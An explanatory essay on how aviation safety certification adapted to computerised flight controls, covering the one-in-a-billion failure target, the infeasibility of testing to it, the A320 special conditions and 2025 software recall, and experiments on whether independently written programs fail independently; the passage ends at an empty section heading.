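# How safety certification lagged new technology in aviation, nuclear power and cars, and what that says about AI training

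## How certification shows that a machine is safe

Certification is a regulator's finding, made before a design is put to use, that the design meets safety requirements. An airliner needs certification before it carries passengers, and a power reactor needs a licence on similar grounds before it runs. European authorities approve each car model before sale, while in the United States manufacturers declare that their vehicles meet the rules. All three industries developed their safety evidence for particular kinds of machine, then adopted technology for which much of that evidence no longer held. Aircraft makers put computers into flight controls, reactor builders put software into protection systems, and carmakers used machine learning to recognise what is on the road. New methods of showing safety took years to work out, and in some cases decades. A similar worry about AI is that developers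 could adopt a new way of training models before anyone knows how to show that the resulting models are safe.

### What a regulator certifies

The computer scientist John Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, describes all certification as the scrutiny of an argument that uses evidence about a system to justify claims about its safety. The argument must cover what happens when parts break or conditions around the system are abnormal, and developing it changes the design. In his example, a designer can add a system that automatically detects and suppresses fires in an aircraft's cargo hold, but the manufacturer then has to show that the system will work when needed and that it creates no new hazards.

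When a manufacturer applies to certify a new aircraft type, the regulator (in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration, or FAA) first decides which rules apply. If the aircraft has novel features that existing rules do not cover, the regulator may add requirements for that type, called special conditions. The manufacturer then proposes how it will show compliance. The FAA certifies only complete aircraft and engines, not flight computers or their software, because many dangerous situations have come from interactions among systems that engineers thought were separate. In one incident that Rushby cites, the slats on the wing's leading edge, which provide extra lift, retracted during takeoff because of false signals about a thrust reverser.

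The FAA accepts several kinds of evidence in its guidance on airliner systems, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The traditional kinds are tests and direct inspection, which can fully establish how a simple system behaves. Analysis means listing the ways each function can fail, tracing the effects on the aircraft and estimating how often the failures will combine. Service history is the record of similar equipment already flying. Development assurance means controlling how people write requirements, design the system and check it, to catch their mistakes. The FAA lets applicants rely on it when they can't test every state of the system, either because nobody can determine them all or because there are too many.

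A change of technology weakens service history more directly than it weakens other evidence of safety. An applicant who relies on an older system's record has to identify the differences between the two systems and explain why the record still applies. For the most serious failures, the FAA expects a close match in both design and operating conditions. A close match is hard to define for software. The reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini ask whether building an automatic landing system is similar to building a fly-by-wire system, in which computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, and if so how similar. They conclude in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that no convincing measure of this similarity exists.

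### Standards and safety cases

Industries organise this evidence in two main ways. In a standards-based approach, the applicant follows published guidelines on which activities to carry out and which documents to produce. The classic example is DO-178B, the 1992 guidelines for aircraft software, which list 66 objectives for the most critical programs and 28 for the least critical that have any. In the other approach, the applicant writes a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. The regulator may fix the general form of the safety case, but the applicant mostly chooses the methods.

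Rushby sees strengths in both standards and safety cases. A standard holds an industry's accumulated experience, and a system that meets it is very likely to be adequately safe. But committees revise standards slowly, and a generic standard can be too demanding in one area of a system and too lax in another. A safety case can fit one system precisely, and it leaves room for new designs and new ways of checking them. However, it may lack the collective scrutiny that goes into a standard. After a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found its safety case worthless.

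Rushby points out that the people who draft a standard are in effect building a generic safety case for a whole class of systems, but they seldom write the argument down. They publish only the list of evidence it led them to require. An applicant with an unfamiliar design can then supply every item on the list even though the unwritten reasoning no longer holds, and the regulator has no written argument to check the design against.

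### The one-in-a-billion figure

The FAA sorts failures into five categories by their effect on the aircraft and the people in it, and the worse the effect, the rarer the failure has to be.

| Category | Typical effect | FAA's term for the allowed frequency | Upper limit per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | None |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 10⁻³ |
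| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possible injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ |

"Extremely improbable" means that nobody expects the failure to occur in the entire operating life of all aircraft of the type. Rushby shows how a number can follow from those words. Suppose that 100 aircraft of a type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years:

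100 × 3,000 × 33 ≈ 10⁷ flight hours

For a catastrophe to be unlikely over that span, the combined rate from all causes has to stay below about 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. If each aircraft has 10 critical systems, each with 10 possible catastrophic failure conditions, dividing that limit among the 100 conditions leaves 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one in a billion, for each.

The figure originally came from accident records. In the 1960s, British regulators preparing to certify Concorde estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all systems together. They divided this among an assumed hundred catastrophic conditions, which left 10⁻⁹ for each.

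Both routes depend on round numbers chosen when fleets were smaller. For a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of seeing a given one-in-a-billion failure at about 0.1. If a hundred failure conditions each had the maximum permitted probability, and each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year, such a fleet would have about nine catastrophes on average. The FAA says that the values are aids to judgement and were never accident targets, and that it has kept them because aircraft certified this way have proved acceptably safe in service. It also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however small its calculated probability, unless it agrees that the failure is so implausible that it will never happen.

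### Why testing cannot confirm the figure

Suppose that a system fails at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it gets through t hours of testing without a failure is e^(−λt). To claim with confidence C that the true rate is below λ, a tester needs a run so long that a system failing at rate λ would survive it with a probability of only 1 − C. Setting e^(−λt) equal to 1 − C gives the failure-free time required:

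t = ln(1/(1 − C)) / λ

At 95% confidence the numerator is ln 20, or about 3. If λ is 10⁻⁹, the test must run for 3 billion hours without a failure, or 4.6 billion for 99% confidence. A single copy running day and night would need about 340,000 years to reach 3 billion hours. Rushby's hypothetical fleet would fly 10 million hours in its whole life, or one three-hundredth of the 3 billion.

Littlewood and Strigini get a similar answer by asking what an observer should believe after a successful test. Someone who starts with no opinion and sees a program run for t hours without failing should give only even odds that it will last another t hours. A strong prior belief can shorten the test, but then the conclusion comes nearly all from that belief. If the requirement is even odds of surviving a million hours and the test lasts a thousand, the observer more or less has to believe before the test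 that the program meets the requirement.

In 1993 the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no statistical method of the time could feasibly show that such software was reliable enough. The requirement they used was a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. If a system just met that requirement, testing one copy would take over a million years on average to produce the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years, and test budgets for such systems rarely covered more than ten copies.

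Butler and Finelli then examined reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the failures that testers find and fix. Their data came from an earlier experiment, in which removing six bugs cut one program's probability of failure per input from 0.98 to under 0.001. They extended the trend and calculated that 23 bugs would have to be removed before the program met the requirement, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. Across the six programs in the experiment, this time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that testers find the frequently triggered faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find and removing it improves reliability less.

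Butler and Finelli conceded an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but that engineers can test quickly. If a program receives one input a month and needs a tenth of a second to process it, engineers could test the necessary inputs in 16 days. Flight controls handle ten or more inputs every second, so the exception does not apply to them.

### Redundancy and the assumption of independence

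For hardware, engineers reach very low failure probabilities by multiplying. John Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, a study of redundancy in aviation regulation, gives the basic sum. If a unit has a probability of 0.0001 of failing over some period, and a second unit can take over its work, the probability that both fail in that period is

0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001

The redundant pair is ten thousand times less likely to fail than either unit alone, and nobody has had to test the pair for long enough to observe that. Downer argues that redundancy is therefore as much a way to prove reliability as to design for it, because it lets engineers claim levels that no laboratory test could show.

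Multiplying the failure probabilities of backup units is valid only if the units fail independently. In a common-cause failure, several supposedly separate parts fail for one shared reason. In June 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost power in all four engines, an event the industry had thought so improbable that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. In July 1989 an engine on a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and the fragments cut all three hydraulic systems, which were meant to back each other up. The FAA therefore counts a set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent, and it does not allow a single failure to be catastrophic.

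When failures have physical causes, an applicant can do a lot to justify assuming that duplicate units fail independently, for instance by putting them in different places with separate power supplies and shielding. Butler and Finelli thought this assumption was reasonable for hardware protected in this way.

Software does not wear out or break as hardware does. A software fault is a design mistake that is present in every copy from the first day and has no effect until a particular input triggers it. A backup computer running the same program receives the same input, so it produces the same error.

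Europe's Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded on its maiden flight in June 1996, after both of its units for measuring position and motion shut down. The units were identical, with one active and the other on standby. In *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board traced the loss to software that tried to convert a velocity-related number into a 16-bit format too small to hold it. The standby unit shut down first, and the active unit followed within a tenth of a second for the same reason. Neither unit had a hardware fault. The specification required the processor to stop on any error, which makes sense if errors come from random hardware faults and a working backup is available. The board blamed a culture that had considered only such faults.

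The engineers had also wrongly trusted the software's service history. They had reused it from Ariane 4, where it worked, and nobody tested the units on the new rocket's trajectory, which produced much higher horizontal velocities. The calculation that failed served no purpose after lift-off.

Safety margins, which mechanical engineers also rely on, do not transfer well to software either. A beam that holds twice the expected load will also hold the expected load, because its behaviour changes smoothly with stress, but a program can handle one input correctly and fail on a nearly identical one. Littlewood and Strigini add that building the same functions entirely in hardware would not help, since an equally complicated circuit can have just as many design faults.

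One proposed remedy is N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and the system votes on their outputs. Butler and Finelli considered three versions that each fail on one execution in a million. If the versions fail independently, two or more will fail together about three times in 10¹² executions. At one execution a second, the probability of failure in an hour of operation is about 10⁻⁸. Without independence, that probability could be anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred. Experiments had already given evidence against independence for ordinary programs. Testing could never establish it at the level airliners need, because joint failures could be common enough to invalidate the calculation but too rare to appear in a century of testing. Butler and Finelli called the result "a terrible bind", in which regulators either lower the requirement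 to something testable or stop expecting experiments to confirm it.

### What regulators accept instead

In aviation, regulators kept the requirement and turned to development assurance for software. That leaves a puzzle, since DO-178B calls for evidence that a program is correct, while the safety requirement is a failure rate. Rushby connects the two by way of the chance that a program contains no dangerous fault at all:

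P(failure) ≤ P(program is imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect)

In his account, nuclear regulators assume that the program is imperfect, which sets the first term to 1, and ask for random tests to bring the second down, typically to one failure in a thousand demands. A reactor's protection system acts only when something else has gone wrong, so the figure is per demand, and by the test-time formula only about 3,000 failure-free demands are needed for 95% confidence. Aviation regulators in effect set the second term to 1, so everything depends on how far a disciplined process can be trusted to produce a program free of dangerous faults.

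Littlewood and Strigini doubted that evidence of a good process could justify that much confidence. If a method has succeeded in all n of its past uses, an observer with no prior opinion should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in a row, the chance of failure is still one in twelve. They found that combining such a record with long testing helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude required.

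In the retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by that conclusion. Cheap computing had made far longer simulated tests possible, and the main doubt was now whether to trust the test equipment and its way of judging right answers. Some practitioners had meanwhile used the argument to defend aviation's practice. They said that since nobody can demonstrate a failure probability of one in a billion, regulators were right to certify software without a demonstrated probability. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed. They thought that a calculation that reveals weak grounds for confidence is useful, and that the limits are a reason to choose designs that are easier to test and to record how well each method works in practice.

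### Measuring the delay

Assurance lag is the time from a technology's first service to the first general method for showing that it is safe. First service is the date when people begin to depend on the technology for their safety. A general method is one that a regulator accepts from any applicant without negotiating new terms. A third date, the first stopgap, marks the first provisional arrangement used in the meantime, such as special conditions for one aircraft or a mechanical backup behind a computer.

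Regulators can write stopgap rules before a new technology enters service. British regulators wrote their probability categories in the 1960s for Concorde alone, and the aircraft began carrying passengers in 1976. The FAA adopted the approach for airliners in general in September 1982, an American lag of about six years from Concorde's first passenger service.

A stopgap can also stay in use for a long time. The FAA was still catching up with earlier designs when it issued *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule that standardises safety assessment for airliner systems, including flight controls. The revised rules cover novel features that previously required special conditions, a slower and more expensive route, according to the aviation news service AIN (2024).

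## Certifying the Airbus A320's computer flight controls

Before the Airbus A320, airliners with electrical flight controls could still fly if those controls failed. Concorde's analogue system had a mechanical backup for pitch, roll and yaw. The Airbus A310 of the early 1980s had digital computers for its slats, flaps and spoilers, and losing them gave the crew more work but left the aircraft flyable. Briere, Favre and Traverse (2001), in *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft*, date the change to the A320, in which computers control every surface and the system must be available in all circumstances. The three were engineers at Aerospatiale, the French manufacturer that designed Concorde's electrical controls.

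Airbus applied for French and American certification of the A320 on 7 February 1984. Under a 1973 agreement between the two governments, the FAA could accept French findings and add whatever it thought necessary for an equal level of safety. France, Germany, Britain and the Netherlands jointly certified the aircraft in February 1988. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (1988) took effect on 15 December 1988, the day the agency planned to certify the aircraft. The FAA waived the usual 30-day wait after publication.

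### What the existing rules took for granted

The American rules for airliners were written when rods, cables and pulleys connected the cockpit to the hydraulic actuators that move the control surfaces. Pilots of those aircraft could still steer after the generators stopped, so the rule on losing normal electrical power referred to a period of at least five minutes. The A320's flight controls need electricity continuously, and the FAA now called the five-minute period irrelevant to modern designs.

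The lightning rules covered only the ignition of fuel vapour and damage to the structure and skin, because a steel cable carries no signal for lightning to corrupt. Other rules limited how hard a pilot should have to push or pull the controls, but the limits were meant for a control column, and the A320 has a small sidestick beside each pilot instead. Engineers also used to calculate the loads on the tail and wings from how the pilot moved the controls, but in the A320 a computer decides how far each control surface moves.

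### How the flight controls work

When a pilot pulls the sidestick back, the computers treat its position as a request for a certain vertical acceleration. They compare the request with the sensor readings and move the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that raise or lower the nose. Moving the stick sideways requests a rate of roll, which the computers produce with the ailerons and spoilers on the wings.

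Two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) and three spoiler and elevator computers (SECs) share this work. All five run at once, and one is enough to fly the aircraft safely. Each computer has a command channel and a physically separate monitoring channel, each with its own processor, memory, power supply and software. The command channel drives the surface while the monitoring channel calculates where the surface should be. If their results differ by more than a set threshold for long enough, relays cut the computer's outputs and the computer next in priority takes over.

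If the threshold is too tight, small differences between sensors will disconnect healthy computers, and if it is too wide, real errors will reach the control surfaces. Briere and colleagues describe how the designers checked that the aircraft's handling and structure could tolerate errors too small or too brief to detect.

Comparing two channels would not reveal a design mistake they shared, so Airbus used two dissimilar types of computer. Thomson-CSF built the elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) around one microprocessor, and SFENA and Aerospatiale built the spoiler and elevator computers (SECs) around another. The two types also had different teams and functional specifications. The system contains four software packages, although one could have performed the same functions. Researchers dispute how much independence such dissimilarity provides.

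The computers also change how they respond to the stick when they lose information. The normal control laws, which use feedback from the aircraft's motion, need at least two independent sources that agree. After two or three failures the computers may have nothing left to compare, and they revert to direct laws, which move a surface in proportion to how far the pilot moves the stick. One type of computer contains the normal laws, while the other contains only the direct ones.

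If all the electronics fail, pilots still have mechanical control of the rudder and of the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail whose angle tilts the nose up or down. The rudder mainly swings the nose sideways, but this also rolls the aircraft enough that the designers did not need a mechanical link to the ailerons. They also limited how far back the centre of gravity could be, which kept the A320 stable enough to fly without electronic help.

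Airbus calculated probabilities only for physical hardware faults. It qualitatively assessed design mistakes, including those in software. None of the FAA's conditions set requirements for how programmers should write or check the flight-control software. DO-178B, a revised industry guideline for airborne software, was not published until 1992.

### The special conditions

The first of the eight conditions deals with the electronic controls. Airbus had to show that the A320 could keep flying and land safely after its engine-driven generators had permanently stopped, at night, in cloud and at the worst point of the flight. The crew had to be able to restart the engines, and the aircraft had to last 30 minutes in cloud and then keep flying in clear weather for as long as its maximum certified flight duration required. One commenter thought the aircraft needed only enough power to reach an alternate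 airport. The FAA replied that nobody could estimate how long that would take for airlines operating all over the world. If the generators fail, a small turbine drops into the airstream and begins supplying emergency power after about seven seconds. Batteries run the flight controls until then.

The same condition required that a total loss of the electronic controls be extremely improbable if the aircraft could not fly and land safely without them. Airbus also had to show that nothing could unintentionally alter a command on its way to the actuators, or that any alteration would leave the aircraft controllable and its control loops stable. A control loop measures the aircraft's motion and corrects it, and can become unstable if the correction is too strong or too late. The FAA listed electromagnetic interference, power fluctuations, engine debris, extreme temperatures, fire and "any other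 spurious signals" as possible causes of altered commands.

The A320's hydraulics also relied on the computers. The A320 had two powered actuators where other recent large airliners had three. The FAA accepted that it was equally redundant because its computers and sensors were better at detecting faults, but then required the actuators, computers and sensors together to survive any failure not shown to be extremely improbable.

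The second condition connects the strength of the structure to the reliability of the computers. Engineers normally design an airframe to withstand 1.5 times the largest load they expect in service. The A320's computers reduce some loads by moving the control surfaces in gusts, so a failure of the system can increase the load on the structure. For any one failure, the risk is roughly

P(structure breaks) ≈ P(system has failed) × P(load exceeds strength, given that failure)

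If the system rarely fails, the structure needs less extra strength to keep the overall risk the same. The FAA still required the full safety factor of 1.5 at the moment of failure, but for the rest of the flight it allowed a factor between 1.0 and 1.5, depending on the probability of the failure. Overestimating the computers' reliability would therefore leave the airframe too weak.

For this reason the FAA required the systems to be monitored in service for long enough to confirm that they were as reliable as Airbus had estimated. If they were not, the aircraft might need different maintenance schedules, lower loads or new operating limits. Two commenters asked the FAA to delete the requirement. One argued that failure analysis before certification should be enough, and the other argued that existing maintenance rules already covered the issue. The FAA answered that those rules did not require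 anyone to report failed components. In effect, the FAA certified the aircraft on a provisional reliability estimate and arranged to collect the missing evidence from passenger flights.

Engine controls came third. A computer manages each A320 engine, and the FAA required it to be as reliable as the hydromechanical controls it replaced, which lost control of thrust about once in 100,000 hours. Unlike one in a billion, this figure is within reach of observation. By the test-time formula, 300,000 failure-free hours would support it with 95% confidence, and 100 aircraft flying 3,000 hours each would accumulate that in a year. If the two engines fail independently, the probability that both lose thrust control in the same hour is

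10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

The FAA openly stated the assumption of independence, which would not hold for a programming mistake shared by both engines' computers. One commenter considered the condition unnecessary because existing rules already required engines to be isolated from each other and to fail safely. The FAA pointed out that nearly all the good experience under those rules came from hydromechanical controls. The same condition let Airbus keep thrust levers that don't move when the automatic system changes thrust, as long as pilots had other adequate cues.

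The fourth condition required that radio transmitters and lightning not affect critical systems. Airbus could expose the equipment and its wiring to 200 volts per metre, at frequencies from 10 kilohertz to 20 gigahertz, without counting any shielding by the airframe. Or it could count the shielding but assume much stronger fields outside, with peaks of up to 14,000 volts per metre. The FAA derived these outside fields from a database of American transmitters and assumed minimum distances, such as 50 feet from mobile transmitters at an airport. Some commenters wanted 100 volts per metre, and one wanted to count a disturbance as acceptable if the aircraft could still land. The FAA rejected both. It accepted a disturbed input if the output stayed within its design limits, but it did not count a pilot restoring the system as protection.

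Engineers now had to consider repeated disturbances from lightning as well as damage. One test case had 24 strokes within two seconds, because a computer that withstands a single pulse may still malfunction under a series.

The fifth condition introduced ratings for how the aircraft handles after its flight controls fail. "Satisfactory" meant that the pilot could fly to full standards with routine effort, and "adequate" that the pilot could continue the flight and land safely with more effort. "Controllable" meant that the pilot could not continue and land safely with the aircraft as it was, but could bring it back to a safe condition. Within the normal range of flight, Airbus had to achieve at least "adequate" in moderate turbulence after probable failures, and in light turbulence after improbable ones. The A320 was the first aircraft for which the FAA used such a system for flight-control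 failures. The FAA's older rules had no graded scale for an aircraft whose behaviour changes with each combination of failed computers and sensors.

A sixth set of requirements covered flight envelope protection, the functions that stop pilots from exceeding limits on speed, attitude and acceleration. In normal operation the A320's computers do not let it stall, so Airbus switched off the protection in test flights to measure the stalling speed. One commenter wanted pilots to be able to override the limits, but the FAA considered them wide enough for safe manoeuvring, since the system had to permit at least 65 degrees of bank and, with flaps retracted, at least 2.5 g. It also required that failures, including sensor failures, never narrow the limits so far that the crew could not manoeuvre safely. False readings from blocked angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing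 meets the air, could trigger the stall protection and push the nose down continuously. In a later directive, the FAA ordered upgrades to the ELACs of the whole A320 family so that they would better detect blocked sensors.

The seventh condition concerned the sidesticks, which do not move together, so neither pilot can feel what the other is doing. Three commenters objected to this. The FAA conceded that research showed some form of coupling was "highly desirable", but it did not consider uncoupled sticks unsafe in themselves. It required flight tests and a design that let either pilot safely correct or override the other.

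The FAA had not yet certified the A320 when one crashed at Habsheim in France in 1988, killing people on board. The crash led the FAA to change the last condition, on the flight recorder. In older aircraft, investigators could infer the pilot's actions from the positions of the control surfaces. They could not do so reliably with computers in between, so the FAA had already proposed recording both the actions and the positions. An organisation that had sent observers to the crash investigation then asked for more measurements and faster sampling. The FAA disliked making such changes late in a certification, but it accepted nearly all of them because of the accident.

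### The request for a mechanical backup

One commenter asked the FAA to require an independent mechanical backup for the electronic controls. The agency refused. It said the industry had experience with fly-by-wire in military aircraft, the space shuttle and the secondary controls of airliners, such as flaps and spoilers. It did not accept that electronic controls had to be less reliable than mechanical ones, and it noted that the A320 already had mechanical rudder and pitch trim.

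The experience with airliners was weaker evidence than the FAA made it sound. Briere and colleagues explain that the A310's designers could accept losing its computer-driven flaps and spoilers in some circumstances. A good record with those parts is little help in judging elevators and ailerons that must never all fail. Its relevance depends on how similar the systems are, which Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure.

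The existing mechanical controls were a better reason, but they were not the full backup that the commenter wanted. The FAA said they could keep the aircraft flying "for a period of time" during a short interruption of the electronics. Its decision therefore depended on the claim that a permanent loss of the electronics was extremely improbable. Airbus could support that claim with calculations for hardware failures, but for a design mistake common to all five computers it had only dissimilar designs and qualitative assessment.

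### From one model to all airliners

The stopgap special conditions came early. The FAA adapted the one on maximum dive speed from a French condition dated April 1986, almost two years before the A320's European certification. General rules took much longer, and the FAA issued its revised rule on system safety assessments only in 2024. The assurance lag for this part of the evidence is about 36 years, measured from European certification. That is an upper limit for the special conditions as a whole, since the FAA can move a single subject, such as lightning protection, into the general rules sooner by a separate amendment.

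### The 2025 recall

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command in smooth air at 35,000 feet. It lost about 100 feet, and 22 of the 124 people on board suffered minor injuries, according to a US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) record reproduced by the independent archive NTSB Reports (2025). The autopilot stayed engaged, and the crew diverted to Tampa. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigation agency BEA, says the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds and probably happened during a switch from one ELAC to the other. Briere and colleagues had described such a switch as almost instant, with little or no jerk.

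On 28 November Airbus told operators that intense solar radiation could corrupt flight-control data. Its alert, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), traced the weakness to one software version, L104, running on one model of flight-control computer, the ELAC B. Earlier versions were unaffected. In the worst case the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. European and American regulators ordered airlines to fix the problem before the next flight, in most cases by going back to the previous version, L103+.

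The order covered around 6,000 aircraft worldwide, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue*. About 550 aircraft in the United States needed the work, which the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated would take three hours each. Nation Thailand's *Airbus Confirms A320 Fleet Fix Near Completion After Global Safety Scare* quotes Airbus as saying that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed it by the following Monday.

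A software update can make a computer more vulnerable to radiation because software is part of the protection. Designers expect that a single energetic particle can flip a bit in a processor or its memory. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) lists the usual defences, such as comparing channels and storing three copies of critical values. Daniels, who helped write the current guidelines for aircraft software, suspects that L104 added a function that the other channel did not cross-check, but calls this a guess. Thales, which makes the ELAC, told Reuters that it was not responsible for the software behind the function in question (Hepher, 2025, *Airbus A320 repairs must be before next flight, bulletin shows*).

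If Airbus is right about L104, the update introduced the flaw, so decades of safe flying with earlier versions could not have revealed it. The NTSB's investigation was still open in May 2026. In July, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) still called the ELAC malfunction a "possible contributing factor". EASA kept L104 off the affected aircraft but allowed airlines to install later versions that Airbus approves.

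## Whether independently written programs fail independently

Airbus gave the A320 two types of flight-control computer so that one design mistake would be unlikely to disable all five computers. The protection this provides depends on how often separately written programs fail on the same inputs. Researchers have been measuring that since the 1980s, first with programs written by students and recently with programs written by AI models.

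### The claim for N-version programming

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and his colleagues proposed N-version programming in the 1970s. In the three-version form, the system fails when at least two versions fail on the same input. If each version fails with probability p, and the failures are independent, the probability of that is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3p²

Based on this arithmetic, Avizienis suggested that developers could combine versions that had skipped verification testing and get higher reliability at lower cost. Other supporters wanted to test safety-critical programs by running two versions against each other and assuming that both were right wherever they agreed. One proposal was to buy the versions by mail order from hobbyists. Swedish State Railways already ran two programs in its signalling around Gothenburg and turned the signals red when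 the programs disagreed.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested statistically whether independently written programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification. The program reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. To decide, it checks 15 mostly geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and produces 241 results for each case.

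Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification to remove ambiguities that an earlier experiment had exposed. They told the students not to discuss the work and gave them 15 worked examples for debugging. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests. The tests were different for each student, because a common set would have filtered out the shared faults that Knight and Leveson were looking for.

Knight and Leveson ran the 27 accepted programs on a million random cases and compared their answers with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. A version failed a case if any of its 241 results was wrong. Each case represented an unusual event that might occur every ten minutes in a real radar system, so the million cases were equivalent to about 20 years of service.

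The programs were good. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases, and the worst failed 9,656 times. The average failure rate was 0.0007. However, two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases:

| Versions failing on the same case | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Some joint failures would happen by chance even among independent programs. For any one case, the probability is

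P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(none fails) − P(exactly one fails)

and both terms on the right follow from the versions' individual failure rates. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming*, a blog post, puts the expected number at 127 in a million cases. The standard deviation is about 11, so the observed number is some 100 standard deviations too high. Knight and Leveson calculated 100.51, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

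Shared teaching did not explain the result. One Virginia program and one Irvine program failed together on 325 cases, and all the common faults the researchers found in a preliminary analysis appeared in programs from both universities. The program written by the student with the most real-time programming experience also shared several faults with others.

The researchers traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the task required. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, looked for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. That omission caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did.

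A later study of the faults, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990), also found seemingly unrelated mistakes that caused different programs to fail on the same inputs. Some special cases were evidently difficult to handle in several parts of the program. Preventing identical mistakes would therefore not be enough to make the programs fail independently.

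### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph objected that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom exercise rather than proper N-version programming. They thought that 200 acceptance tests were far too few and that a six-page specification was too small to give programmers room to differ. Their own flight-control experiment at UCLA had a 64-page specification and strict rules on communication. The teams removed 82 faults from the six versions before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

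In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson (1990) answered that a count of identical faults doesn't measure how often programs fail together, and that the UCLA team had published no test of independence. They said the UCLA specification was long because it dictated the algorithms, which made the versions more alike. Their students' programs were also more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates.

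Their best evidence came from a NASA project in which four universities wrote 20 versions of a program, using a method close to UCLA's. Kelly took part, and the team also rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently. That makes it hard to blame the 1986 result on careless procedure.

Peter Bishop, of the British safety consultancy Adelard, raised a different doubt in *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995), which covers nine experiments. The missile program combines many intermediate results with the logical operation OR, whose output is true if any input is true. An error in one input has no effect while another input is true. Unrelated errors in two versions can therefore stay hidden most of the time and then cause failures on the same cases. Bishop estimated that this could make joint failures 10 to 100 times as common as they would be if the versions failed independently,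 enough to account for the excess that Knight and Leveson saw. He called their task a possible worst case. But every program masks some errors in this way, and the NASA task produced many joint failures although it involved little masking.

Bishop also found that many shared faults came from the specification. In a reactor-protection experiment at Karlsruhe in Germany, specification faults made up 12 of the 104 faults found overall, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Knight and Leveson believed that none of the shared faults in their own experiment came from the specification. Hiring more programmers to work from the same specification does not protect against such faults.

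### Why some inputs defeat many programs

The NASA researchers Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown how programmers who never communicate can produce programs that fail together. Take the whole population of programmers who might do the job. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of them whose programs would fail on x. A randomly chosen program then fails on a random input with probability p, the average of θ. Two programs chosen separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)², and averaging over all inputs gives

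P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

The variance measures how much the inputs differ in difficulty. It is zero only if every input is equally hard, and otherwise the probability of a joint failure is greater than p².

Suppose that 1% of inputs each defeat a program with probability 0.1 and that the rest never do. Then

p = 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

P(both fail) = 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001

If the two programs failed independently, the chance of both failing would be 0.001², or one in a million. The true figure is 100 times higher, because if one program fails, the input must be a hard one, and the other program has a 10% chance of failing on it too. A majority vote among three such programs fails about 2.8 times in 10,000. That is only three or four times less often than a single program, whereas with independent failures it would be more than 300 times less often.

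Eckhardt and Lee considered a case where an average version fails twice in 10,000 runs. If the versions failed independently, five would bring the failure probability below 10⁻⁹. With the spread of difficulty they assumed, it took 17 versions. If most programmers get a particular input wrong, adding versions makes a wrong majority on that input more likely, and beyond some number it can make the whole system less reliable.

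Eckhardt and Lee had to invent their difficulty figures because nobody had measured any. Their result is also an average over all the programs that people might write, so one particular pair could fail together less often than p².

### Making the versions differ on purpose

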